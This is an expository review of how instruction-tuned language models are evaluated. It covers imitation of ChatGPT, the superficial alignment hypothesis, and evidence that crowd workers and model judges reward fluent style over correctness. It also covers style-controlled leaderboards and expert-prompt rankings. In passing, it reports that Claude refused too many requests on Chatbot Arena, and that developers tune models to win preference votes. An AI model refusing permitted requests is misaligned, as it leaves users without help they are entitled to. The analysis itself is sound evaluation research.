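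An actor-critic method keeps the policy, now called the actor, and adds a critic that learns to estimate the expected score from each position. Suppose the critic estimates 90 points and the program makes a move that leads to 80. REINFORCE would make that move more likely because 80 is a high score, but the actor-critic method makes it less likely because 80 is below the estimate. The course text *Policy Gradient Methods* explains that subtracting a baseline of this kind reduces the variance of the updates without changing their expected direction.

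ChatGPT's answer mentions the critic and twice says that it reduces variance. It isn't flawless, since it also lists learned approximations as an improvement, and REINFORCE commonly uses one for its policy. But a student could learn the main idea from it. The imitation's answer consists mostly of four comparisons, and all four are wrong:

| The imitation's claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
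| REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action | REINFORCE has no critic, and adding one is the improvement the user asked about |
| REINFORCE uses a separate actor for each action | One policy covers all the actions |
| Actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor simultaneously, while REINFORCE learns them separately | The actor is the policy |
| Actor-critic methods choose actions from an optimistic estimate, while REINFORCE uses the critic's | The actor chooses the actions, and REINFORCE has no critic to consult |

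Gudibande and colleagues call the answer "*completely* inaccurate". That is a little harsh, since the answer's opening sentence correctly says that the method combines an actor with a critic. But the answer never mentions variance, so it leaves out the reason for using the method.

The imitation model's answer still reads well. Like ChatGPT's, it has an overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that begins with "Overall". It even looks more direct, because every item in its list compares the two methods, as the user asked, while ChatGPT mostly describes actor-critic methods on their own. A very careful lay reader might notice that the opening defines the actor as the policy but the list treats them as two things. A reader has to know what REINFORCE is to catch the other errors.

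### Whether style misled the raters

A single hand-picked example can show that an imitation sometimes writes confident nonsense, but not how often. No expert checked the answers to the 255 prompts for accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues infer from the gap between the ratings and the benchmarks that the workers missed errors, but the ratings and the benchmarks covered different tasks. If many of the prompts asked for stories, ideas or everyday advice, the workers may have been right to rate the imitation about as good as ChatGPT on them.

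The ratings may have been high because the workers missed factual errors or because the prompts were too easy to produce many. The study does not separate these explanations. Gudibande and colleagues recommend using domain experts as graders and a set of very difficult prompts. Neither change would be of much use without the other, because any model can answer easy questions well and non-experts may be unable to check answers to hard ones. Replacing the workers with GPT-4 did not help much. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT somewhat more strongly than the crowd did, but its ratings followed the same trends.

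*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides better evidence that tone can hide errors. The researchers had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 themselves. The workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

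In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark errors and a different group to give overall scores. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own marking, which is fair because they were checking general texts, not specialist ones. But unlike Gudibande and colleagues, they deliberately varied the tone and measured how it affected the error counts. Their results make it quite likely that tone accounts for at least part of the 70 per cent.

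### What the study means for the superficial alignment hypothesis

Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining. The flat benchmark scores support this, and the success of targeted imitation probably does too. The 6,000 machine-written trivia questions are unlikely to have contained most of the extra answers that the 13B model got right, though they may have contained some.

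"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that crowd votes can't establish parity. One imitation model was rated equal to ChatGPT or better on 70 per cent of prompts, but scored half as high as ChatGPT on a factual test. The same sort of vote rated LIMA equal to GPT-4 or better on 43 per cent of prompts, so that result can't rule out a gap of that size. LIMA may not have had such a gap, since it started from a base model five times larger than the largest imitation model in the paper and learned mostly from answers written by people.

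If fine-tuning adds little knowledge, imitating a model with much more knowledge could do harm. Suppose ChatGPT can give the year a minor poet died and LLaMA cannot. Training LLaMA to reproduce the year may teach it to answer such questions with a confident date, whether or not it has learned the correct one. Gudibande and colleagues took this argument from earlier writers and did not test it directly. The argument applies equally to answers written by human experts, so it is also an objection to some of the other data used in light tuning.

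"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists three possible confounders. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate its scores and make the gap look wider. The researchers trained their models only on demonstrations, though they could also have used ChatGPT's preferences for reinforcement learning. They also collected data in simple ways, and choosing questions more carefully might have taught the models more from fewer examples. ChatGPT also had a different base model, but the main conclusion comes from comparing each imitation with its own base model.

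The 2024 version of the paper is somewhat more favorable to imitation than the 2023 version. The 2023 version called imitation "a false promise" and said that only an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better base model could close the gap. The 2024 abstract says that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, and says only that adding more imitation data did not close the gap.

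### Distillation since 2023

Later work overturns part of the pessimism about imitation. Developers now routinely train smaller models on a stronger model's output, and this practice, known as distillation, can greatly improve problem solving. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and 62.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions. It also beat a model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation.

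Factual recall has not improved in the same way. Yao and colleagues tested five models that had learned reasoning only from demonstrations, usually a stronger model's, on two trivia benchmarks. All five had lower average scores than their base models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 63.2 to 47.2 per cent on one benchmark. Yao and colleagues used a model judge that could recognise correct answers in different words, so exact matching cannot explain these falls. However, some failures came from models repeating themselves until they ran out of space, which a model can do without having lost the fact.

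*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with a richer training signal. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had only ChatGPT's finished text. When the smaller model was already pretrained, distillation improved its reasoning but resulted in lower factual recall than ordinary training on the same data. The teacher was confident about the steps of a calculation but much less confident about obscure facts, which were the ones the smaller model had yet to learn. A modified method that used the teacher only where it was confident, followed by standard post-training, closed the gap in recall and kept much of the gain in reasoning.

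## Two models tuned on 1,000 examples each: win rate against accuracy

Gudibande and colleagues took their crowd ratings and factual scores from different questions, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured preferences and accuracy on the same questions. They fine-tuned two copies of the base model Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's general examples and the other on examples of the task used to test both.

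### The equal-budget comparison

The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and SubQA, a set of trivia questions that take two steps to answer. In a typical GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. The training answer contains two smaller questions with their answers, followed by four hash marks and the final answer, 72.

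The two training sets have the same number of examples but different amounts of text. LIMA's examples include many long articles and forum answers, while GSM8K's answers are only a few lines long. However, Raghavendra and colleagues made only three passes over each dataset, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose the LIMA model from versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes.

GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to each test question. It followed the same instructions as the graders in the LIMA study, so it could also answer "neither".

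| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples (%) | Accuracy, task examples (%) | LIMA-tuned model preferred (%) | Task-tuned model preferred (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 | 14.2 |
| SubQA | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 | 23 |

On GSM8K, the task-tuned model solved more than three times as many problems, yet GPT-4o preferred its answer on about 3 of the 1,319 test questions. (The three verdicts add up to only 98.84 per cent, and the paper does not explain the remainder.)

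These figures also imply that GPT-4o, the judge, preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2 per cent of questions. The task-tuned model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher than the LIMA-tuned model's, so it must have been right where the LIMA-tuned model was wrong on at least 31.8 per cent of questions. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer on all but 15.6 per cent of questions. Even if that 15.6 per cent fell entirely within the 31.8 per cent, that leaves 16.2 per cent on which GPT-4o preferred the wrong answer.

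This assumes that the judge and the scoring program evaluated the same answers, and that the program marked them correctly. The paper does not say how the program found the final number in the LIMA-tuned model's prose. It can't have required the hash marks, because a model not trained on that format would have scored close to zero. But if it took the last number in each answer, for example, it would have marked some correct answers wrong because another number came after the result. The true accuracy gap could therefore be somewhat smaller.

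### The two-step questions

A SubQA question chains two facts together. One asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The model has to name Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol. (The paper's sample training answer gives Chief of Staff, which contradicts the dataset's own answer key, so the training data may contain some errors.)

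The task-tuned model was 15 points more accurate, and GPT-4o, the judge, also preferred it, by 57 per cent to 20. The test had only 100 questions, so the true accuracy gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 points, but the preference is too lopsided to be due to chance.

With the same instructions, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model on one task and the less accurate one on the other. If it had preferred the LIMA-tuned model on both tasks, one might conclude that it always votes for the chattier answer, and discount its votes accordingly. But someone who sees only the win rates can't tell on which task its preference matched accuracy.

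However, the agreement does not prove that GPT-4o checked the facts. The task-tuned model answered 36 questions correctly and won 57 comparisons, so it won at least 21 with a wrong answer. Some of those wins may have been fair, since an answer that correctly identifies Shirley Temple before going wrong is better than one that names the wrong actress. Others may have been due to presentation. SubQA's training answers include the line "Let's answer this step-by-step" and end with a full sentence, so they sound much more like an assistant than a number after four hash marks does. GPT-4o also graded accuracy on SubQA, but it had the answer key for that.

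### A toy calculation

A simple calculation with invented voting rules shows how a less accurate model can win. Take the two GSM8K accuracies, 14.7 and 46.5 per cent, and assume that the models make their errors independently and that the judge never calls a tie. Whenever correctness doesn't decide the vote, the judge picks the LIMA-tuned model's chatty answer 90 per cent of the time. The questions then fall into four groups:

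| Which model is right | Calculation | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.147 × 0.465 | 6.8 |
| Neither | 0.853 × 0.535 | 45.6 |
| Only the LIMA-tuned model | 0.147 × 0.535 | 7.9 |
| Only the task-tuned model | 0.853 × 0.465 | 39.7 |

If the judge notices no errors, style decides every vote, and the LIMA-tuned model wins 90 per cent of comparisons.

Now suppose the judge notices every error. On the 47.6 per cent of questions where exactly one model is right, the judge picks that model, which adds 7.9 points to the LIMA-tuned model's win rate. On the other 52.4 per cent, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the judge chooses on style. The LIMA-tuned model wins 90 per cent of these, which adds 47.2 points. Its total win rate is 55 per cent, even though the other model is three times as accurate.

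If the judge notices half the errors, the LIMA-tuned model keeps its 47.2 points from the questions where the models are both right or both wrong. It gets half of the 7.9 points, or 3.9, from questions where the judge sees that it alone is right. On the 23.8 per cent of questions where one answer is wrong and the judge doesn't notice, it takes 90 per cent, or 21.4 points. The total is about 73 per cent. In general, if the judge notices a share *n* of the errors, the LIMA-tuned model's win rate is

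$$W = 0.9 - 0.35\,n$$

Missed errors account for the difference between 55 and 90 per cent. The rest of the advantage comes from letting style decide when both answers are right or both are wrong, and a more careful judge would not remove it. A judge that noticed every error and had no style preference would give the LIMA-tuned model only 34 per cent. If that judge could also call a tie whenever both answers were right or both were wrong, the LIMA-tuned model would win 7.9 per cent of comparisons and lose 39.7 per cent. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its judges a "no preference" option because a forced choice between equally correct or equally incorrect answers adds noise. A forced choice also adds a consistent bias when the judge prefers one style.

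The assumption of independent errors is probably wrong, because both models are likely to fail on hard problems. But correcting it would raise the LIMA-tuned model's win rate. If the task-tuned model solved every problem that the LIMA-tuned model solved, the two would be both right or both wrong on 68.2 per cent of questions, and the LIMA-tuned model would win 61 per cent even with a judge that noticed every error.

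The 90 per cent is only an illustration, because judges' preferences differ. The judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), for example, slightly preferred shorter answers. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, 90 per cent is too low. On these assumptions, a judge that detected half the errors would have given the task-tuned model at least 19.8 per cent of the votes, but GPT-4o gave it 0.24 per cent. "Neither" verdicts may account for some of the gap, but correctness can almost never have decided a vote in the task-tuned model's favour.

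### Why the judge preferred the wrong answers

GPT-4o could surely have solved most of these problems itself, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. A better one is that its task was to choose the answer that "best satisfies" the user, and its instructions don't include correctness as a criterion. By contrast, *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) includes a judging prompt that makes mathematical correctness the main objective and excludes length as a factor.

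The task-tuned model's format may also have lowered its win rate. Its training answers repeat parts of the problem as questions, separate each from its answer with a pair of asterisks, and end with the hash marks. Someone who wanted help with a maths problem might reasonably find this ugly. The answers are also short, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that model judges agreed less with people when people preferred the shorter answer. This doesn't make the win rate a better guide to accuracy, but it does limit the finding, because presentation outweighed a gap of about 30 points in accuracy when one model's answers were unusually bare. To measure the effect of style alone, someone would have to rewrite both models' answers in the same style and run the judge again.

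Judges do better when asked about correctness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave model judges two solutions to a maths problem and asked whether both, only the first, only the second or neither was correct. When exactly one GSM8K solution was right, the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the correct verdict 78 per cent of the time. The smallest judge managed 28 per cent, barely better than guessing among the four verdicts. The large judges also consistently chose more answers from the more accurate of two models, so a model judge can rank models correctly on maths.

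But Stephan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict 70 to 75 per cent of the verdicts from word choice or part-of-speech patterns. When the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, the judges' accuracy was often below 20 per cent. All the models they compared were chat-tuned, so the more accurate ones probably wrote more convincing solutions too. A judge that relies heavily on style would rank those models correctly but get the LIMA comparison backwards, because there the more accurate model had the worse style.

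The comparison is only indirect evidence about expert-level deficits, because checking the answers takes no expertise. Anyone who can do grade-school maths can check a GSM8K answer, and anyone with a search engine can check a SubQA one. Raghavendra and colleagues also used a single model judge and no human graders. They showed that a preference vote can miss errors that are easy to check, so there is little reason to trust one on errors that only a physician would recognise.

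### Scores as the training data grow

Raghavendra and colleagues are among the critics to whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues later replied. To find out whether performance really levels off after a few examples, they fine-tuned Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for each task, from 100 examples up to 15,000. The scores closely followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

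*P* is the score in per cent and *D* is the number of examples. The constant *a* sets the overall level, and a larger *b* means a flatter curve. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48 per cent, close to the 46.5 per cent in the direct comparison. Doubling the data multiplies the score by about 1.095, so 2,000 examples should give 52.5 per cent. Doubling the score would take roughly 200 times as much data. The formula passes 100 per cent at about 280,000 examples, so it must stop holding before that.

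The published constants for Llama-3 8B give these predictions for all the tasks:

| Task and training set | *b* | Relative gain from doubling the data (%) | Score with 100 examples | Score with 1,000 | Score with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GSM8K | 7.66 | 9.5 | 36 | 48 | 62 (7,500 examples) |
| Two-step questions, SubQA | 7.77 | 9.3 | 21 | 28 | 32 (2,700) |
| Following instructions, Conifer | 11.90 | 6.0 | 46 | 56 | 64 (5,000) |
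| Following instructions, Dolly | 21.12 | 3.3 | 38 | 43 | 49 (15,000) |
| Coding, StarCoder | 23.43 | 3.0 | 33 | 36 | 40 (10,000) |

The fit is rough for SubQA, where the model tuned on 1,000 examples scored 36 rather than the predicted 28. With only 100 test questions, a miss of that size isn't surprising.

The number of examples a model needs therefore depends on the task. In coding, 100 examples give about four fifths of the score that 10,000 examples give, which is roughly consistent with the hypothesis. In maths, 100 examples give less than three fifths of the full-data score. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) had already found a similar difference. General assistant ability appeared at around 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, while maths needed much more data.

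Both instruction-following rows use IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints. Conifer's prompts, unlike Dolly's, are full of such constraints, and on these fits 1,000 Conifer examples do better than 15,000 from Dolly. The task-tuned model had a similar advantage over the LIMA-tuned one on GSM8K, because its examples came from the benchmark's own training set. The comparison shows that examples relevant to a task improve performance on it more than general ones do. It doesn't show that LIMA's examples are poor, and the task-tuned model might well do badly on LIMA's own test prompts. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how tuning for one task affects performance on others.

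The base model still matters a lot. In the fits for different model sizes, Llama-3 70B tuned on 1,000 maths examples scores about 69 per cent, higher than the 8B model tuned on all 7,500. LIMA had a 65-billion-parameter base, but the direct comparison used only the 8B model. A larger model tuned on LIMA's examples would probably have solved many more problems.

The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if developers believe that more of it helps. But they checked whether leaked test questions explained the maths curve, and found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private benchmark of the same kind. The first author, Raghavendra, also wrote in a later blog post, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, that further fine-tuning is useful but that collecting the data is expensive compared with the marginal gains.

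### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers Llama-3 8B and 70B gave before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and on GSM8K also for arithmetic errors, using a separate prompt for each type. One answer could have several types of error.

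Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. A developer who glanced at answers from a model tuned on 100 examples would see the right layout and might think the model needed no more tuning. The imitation models had likewise picked up ChatGPT's tone early in training.

The correlations reported with this finding are less convincing than they look. For the 8B model, the total number of mistakes correlated very closely with the number of reasoning errors, with an r² of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for the two-step questions (1 is a perfect straight-line fit). For format errors, the values were 0.93 and 0.83. But there were only four amounts of tuning, and almost any two quantities that both fall across four points will correlate strongly. Also, a wrong maths answer must contain a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so the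 number of reasoning errors is bound to follow the number of wrong answers fairly closely.

The labels are uncertain too. The prompt for reasoning errors stated that the answer was incorrect, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to find fault with the reasoning. Even experts find this kind of work hard. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first mistake in solutions written by models. The first three experts all chose the same step in only 66.7 per cent of the faulty GSM8K solutions kept in the dataset, although they had the reference solutions. Deciding whether a solution contains any reasoning error is easier than finding the first one, so GPT-4o's labels may be better than this suggests. The drop in format errors is the most reliable part of the analysis because it is easy to check whether an answer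 follows the layout.

### Teaching the model new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that fine-tuning adds no knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended, and fine-tuned the model on the events. Its accuracy on direct questions rose from 8 to 65 per cent, but that mostly measures memorisation, since the model was trained on those same questions. Two-step questions, which require the model to use an event to work out something else, are a better test. On these, the base model's accuracy rose from 12 to 37 per cent, and that of a version already trained in two-step reasoning rose from 27 to 55 per cent. So fine-tuning can add facts, though the models still often recalled the events wrongly.

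In another version of the test, the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt, so the model only had to use it. The base model answered 34 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, and the same model tuned on LIMA's examples answered 48 per cent. LIMA's examples had clearly improved more than the model's tone. The version trained on two-step reasoning reached 71 per cent, but it had learned from 2,700 examples rather than 1,000.

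## Errors planted in fluent answers: what model judges penalise

GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's wrong maths answers to another model's correct ones, but the answers differed in layout as well as accuracy, so we can't tell from its votes how much each difference mattered. Feuer and colleagues (September 2024, revised January 2025) edited one model's answers, changing a fact in one version and the style in the others.

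### One wrong fact per answer

The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had learned from 450,000 machine-written examples and then from about 60,000 preference comparisons. That is far more tuning than LIMA had. Feuer and colleagues ran the model on Arena-Hard, where the judge picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The 500 questions, the GPT-4 answers used for comparison, the judge (GPT-4o-mini, to save money) and the judge's instructions stayed the same throughout. Only the 8B model's answers changed:

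| Version | Editor | Change to each answer | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini | Uses as few different words as possible | 8 |
| Wrong | The researchers | Gets one salient fact wrong | 13 |
| Terse | GPT-4o-mini | Drops flourishes, tips and commentary | 63 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | Takes a rude, jeering tone throughout | 96 |

These drops are relative to the model's original score. If that score had been 40.8, as it was with Arena-Hard's standard judge, the wrong facts would have lowered it to about 35.5 and the sarcasm to less than 2.

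The paper prints one set of edits. A user wants a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, and the original answer advises formatting the PDF data consistently with the CSV data so that it is easy to query. The wrong version advises formatting it inconsistently, for the same purpose, and leaves the rest of the long answer unchanged. The original probably already contained an error, because it expands the user's "dqa" as data quality assurance, although someone who wants questions answered from documents almost certainly meant document question answering. The planted errors were therefore added to any mistakes the model had already made.

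The researchers changed only one fact in each answer, while GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole answers, so the table doesn't show that a judge penalises sarcasm seven times as much as falsehood. A single rude sentence might have lowered the score very little. The terse versions also lost some content, because the editing prompt included an instruction to remove "helpful tips", and the judge may have been right to mark them down as less complete. No people graded the edited answers, and a real user might well reject a sneering one.

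However, the result for terse answers is hard to excuse, because the judge's instructions warned against favouring longer responses and stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The terse versions still lost 63 per cent. In a separate test with another 8B model, Feuer and colleagues added real references to the answers, and the score fell by almost half. GPT-4o-mini often called the references unnecessary.

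The unequal doses are also fairly realistic. Specialists often object to a single detail in a fluent answer, such as a wrong drug dose in a page of otherwise sound advice. The 13 per cent drop is informative even without the other three figures, because a model that made an important error in each of its 500 answers kept 87 per cent of its score.

### Why the sub-scores are weaker evidence

Feuer and colleagues also had judges give separate verdicts on five criteria before the overall one. They then measured how closely each sub-score tracked the overall score across models, using Pearson's correlation. The averages for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were:

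| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figures would look much the same whether or not style decides the verdict. If a teacher's marks for handwriting match her overall marks exactly, she may be basing the overall marks on handwriting, or she may give a good handwriting mark to any essay she likes. Better models also tend to be stronger in both knowledge and writing. The models in these experiments ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and almost any sensible measure would put the first near the bottom.

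The paper's factor analysis, a method for finding a few quantities that underlie many correlated scores, gives another reason for caution. In about 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, correctness, completeness and style depended roughly equally on a single factor. Either the three qualities usually occur together or the judge had trouble separating them. The "correctness" sub-score also isn't purely factual, because judges were told to include how well an answer followed the user's style and formatting requests. The edited answers are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the style themselves.

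The correlations between benchmarks are based on only eight models. The standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, and from about −0.42 to 0.86 for its correlation of 0.40 with HELM, so the true correlations could easily be the same. Even a precise estimate of 0.81 would be limited evidence of a judge's validity, because agreement with a chosen reference metric is only one aspect of it, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards*.

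A more worrying result comes from Feuer and colleagues, who replaced Arena-Hard's questions, many of them technical, with questions from forums such as AskHistorians. The ranking of models barely changed. If the judge's verdicts depended heavily on specialist knowledge, we would expect some models to do better in one field than another. The researchers see this as a potential problem for subjects such as medicine and science.

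### More training, measured two ways

To compare judged scores with checkable ones, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) from 19 existing tests with reference answers, 152,380 items in all. It reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. "World knowledge" is a loose label, since it also covers maths, coding and reasoning. They scored Llama-3 8B models after supervised fine-tuning on three public datasets, and again after preference optimisation with DPO:

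| Training | Examples (thousands) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 330 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 390 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 450 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 510 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 200 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 260 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

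Before DPO, the Tulu model scored best of the three on every ground-truth measure and worst on Arena-Hard. Magpie, whose final model supplied the answers for the planted-error test, scored best on Arena-Hard but worst on instruction following and safety.

DPO then more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The margin of error on world knowledge is about half a point, so the fall is probably real. A developer who tracked only Arena-Hard would have missed it. Magpie's safety score, however, rose by five points. The loss of knowledge isn't inevitable. When Feuer and colleagues tried other methods on UltraChat, one called ORPO left world knowledge slightly higher than before, at 23.6, though safety got worse.

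Across a wider range of supervised fine-tuning datasets, larger datasets were associated with better scores on all three ground-truth measures, especially instruction following, but not on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues present this as evidence against LIMA's "less is more" claim. They found the same trends, though weaker, with Mistral-7B as the base model.

However, the comparison mostly uses datasets that other people had built, which differ in content as well as size. Quantity alone wasn't enough. A model tuned on MetaMath, which has 400,000 maths examples, scored 3.3 on maths, compared with 13.8 for Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had about three million examples on many subjects. The comparison doesn't test whether a thousand excellent examples would be enough. But Arena-Hard did not show the benefit of additional data, much as MT-Bench had not with Vicuna.

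### Corrections for length and style

The obvious remedy is to subtract the effect of style. Chatbot Arena's style control does this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here *z* is the measured difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. The regression estimates γ together with the models' strengths, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone. If there are several style features, such as length and number of headers, each has its own *z* and γ.

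According to LMSYS, the later version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length calculates *z* by dividing the difference in length by how much such differences usually vary, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same whether the answers are short or long. LMSYS instead divides the difference by the two answers' combined length. Before a final rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens then differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 by only 0.02. The LMSYS measure seems closer to what a reader would notice.

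Style includes formatting as well as length. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 14th on Chatbot Arena, while correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had described the distinctive lists and line breaks in GPT-4o-mini's winning answers. It had also reported that Claude refused rather too many requests, a problem that correcting for formatting doesn't address.

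Developers have a strong incentive to find whatever the correction leaves out. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that a Llama 4 model on their leaderboard was a version customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena acknowledged that this analysis, too, was observational and that a positive tone might accompany better answers. Such corrections have since spread to model judges. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judged benchmarks and one of several recent attempts to make them reproducible, lists control for length and formatting as part of Arena-Hard's second version.

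These corrections usefully make it harder for a model to rise in the rankings through layout alone. But replacing "always" with "never" barely changes an answer's length, headers or lists, so *z* hardly changes and the corrections have nothing to adjust. A voter who doesn't notice the replacement will also vote the same way.

The toy calculation for the two maths models, where *n* is the share of errors the judge notices, shows how much this matters. Suppose a perfect correction removes the judge's preference for the weaker model's style, so that it picks at random whenever correctness doesn't decide the vote. The weaker model's win rate becomes

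$$W = 0.5 - 0.16\,n$$

With the correction, a judge that notices no errors gives each model half the votes, although one is three times as accurate. If the judge notices half the errors, the weaker model still wins 42 per cent. The correction removes the unfair advantage, but the better model's lead can reflect its accuracy only if the grader can recognise errors.

### Leaderboards of expert questions

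Another approach is to count only votes on difficult questions, in the hope that the people who ask them know more. Chatbot Arena's operators, then called LMArena, introduced an expert leaderboard in November 2025. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads each prompt without the answers and estimates whether it shows expert-level reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5 per cent of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for the older "hard" category.

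The choice of questions makes a real difference. The scores of the top 30 models span 84 points on expert prompts, but on average only 56 points in random samples of all prompts with the same number of votes. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives a striking example from December 2025, with style control already applied:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
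| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On the usual scale for such scores, the general gap means Grok should win about 51 per cent of votes against Claude, but the expert gap means Claude should win about 65 per cent. Expert prompts therefore reveal a difference that remains after the correction for style. The expert ranking also roughly agreed with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work that relies on expert annotation, though few models appeared in both.

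It is less clear that experts are casting the votes. Arena's help pages describe these prompts as the work of "expert contributors", but Arena infers expertise from the question alone. One published example is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. A student could easily have asked that, and a student who needs the explanation would struggle to spot a gap in the proof. Another is a request for a probability to ten decimal places, which the voter presumably didn't already know. By contrast, the writer of a prompt about a misunderstanding between a track crew and a rail controller explains the trade's terminology so precisely that they very likely work in the industry. LMArena expects its tags to be noisier than those of human experts.

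Data from Scale Labs suggest that a filter for difficult questions would catch many of the questions professionals ask but miss a large share. Among its users, 61.2 per cent of medical professionals' questions about their own field and 50.7 per cent of legal professionals' counted as highly difficult. A fluent answer to a less difficult question can still contain a professional error.

LMArena also ranks models by occupation, again using a model to sort the prompts. GPT-4o scored high in medicine and healthcare, although it dropped more than any other model when LMArena moved from hard prompts to expert ones. GPT-4o may have been strong in medicine, but the category includes every prompt on the subject and patients may have cast many of the votes, so its high rank doesn't show that physicians preferred its answers.

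### Newer judges and stricter instructions

Feuer and colleagues used judges from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models are now available. A stronger judge may have factual knowledge that earlier judges lacked, which correcting for style cannot supply. It is still unclear how much that knowledge affects its choice between answers.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested the effect of telling a model judge to prioritise accuracy. It took 500 coding and maths prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, kept the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed, and had GPT-4.1 judge them under different instructions. One set of instructions told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first, even if the other answer was more helpful. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by only half a point, from 53.45 to 52.96 out of 100, which is within the margin of error.

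Individual verdicts were much less stable. The accuracy-first instructions changed the outcome on 26.9 per cent of prompts, but rerunning the standard instructions changed it on 21.2 per cent. After allowing for the noise in both versions, Yorke attributes a difference of 6.7 points to the accuracy-first instructions. The changes mostly cancelled out.

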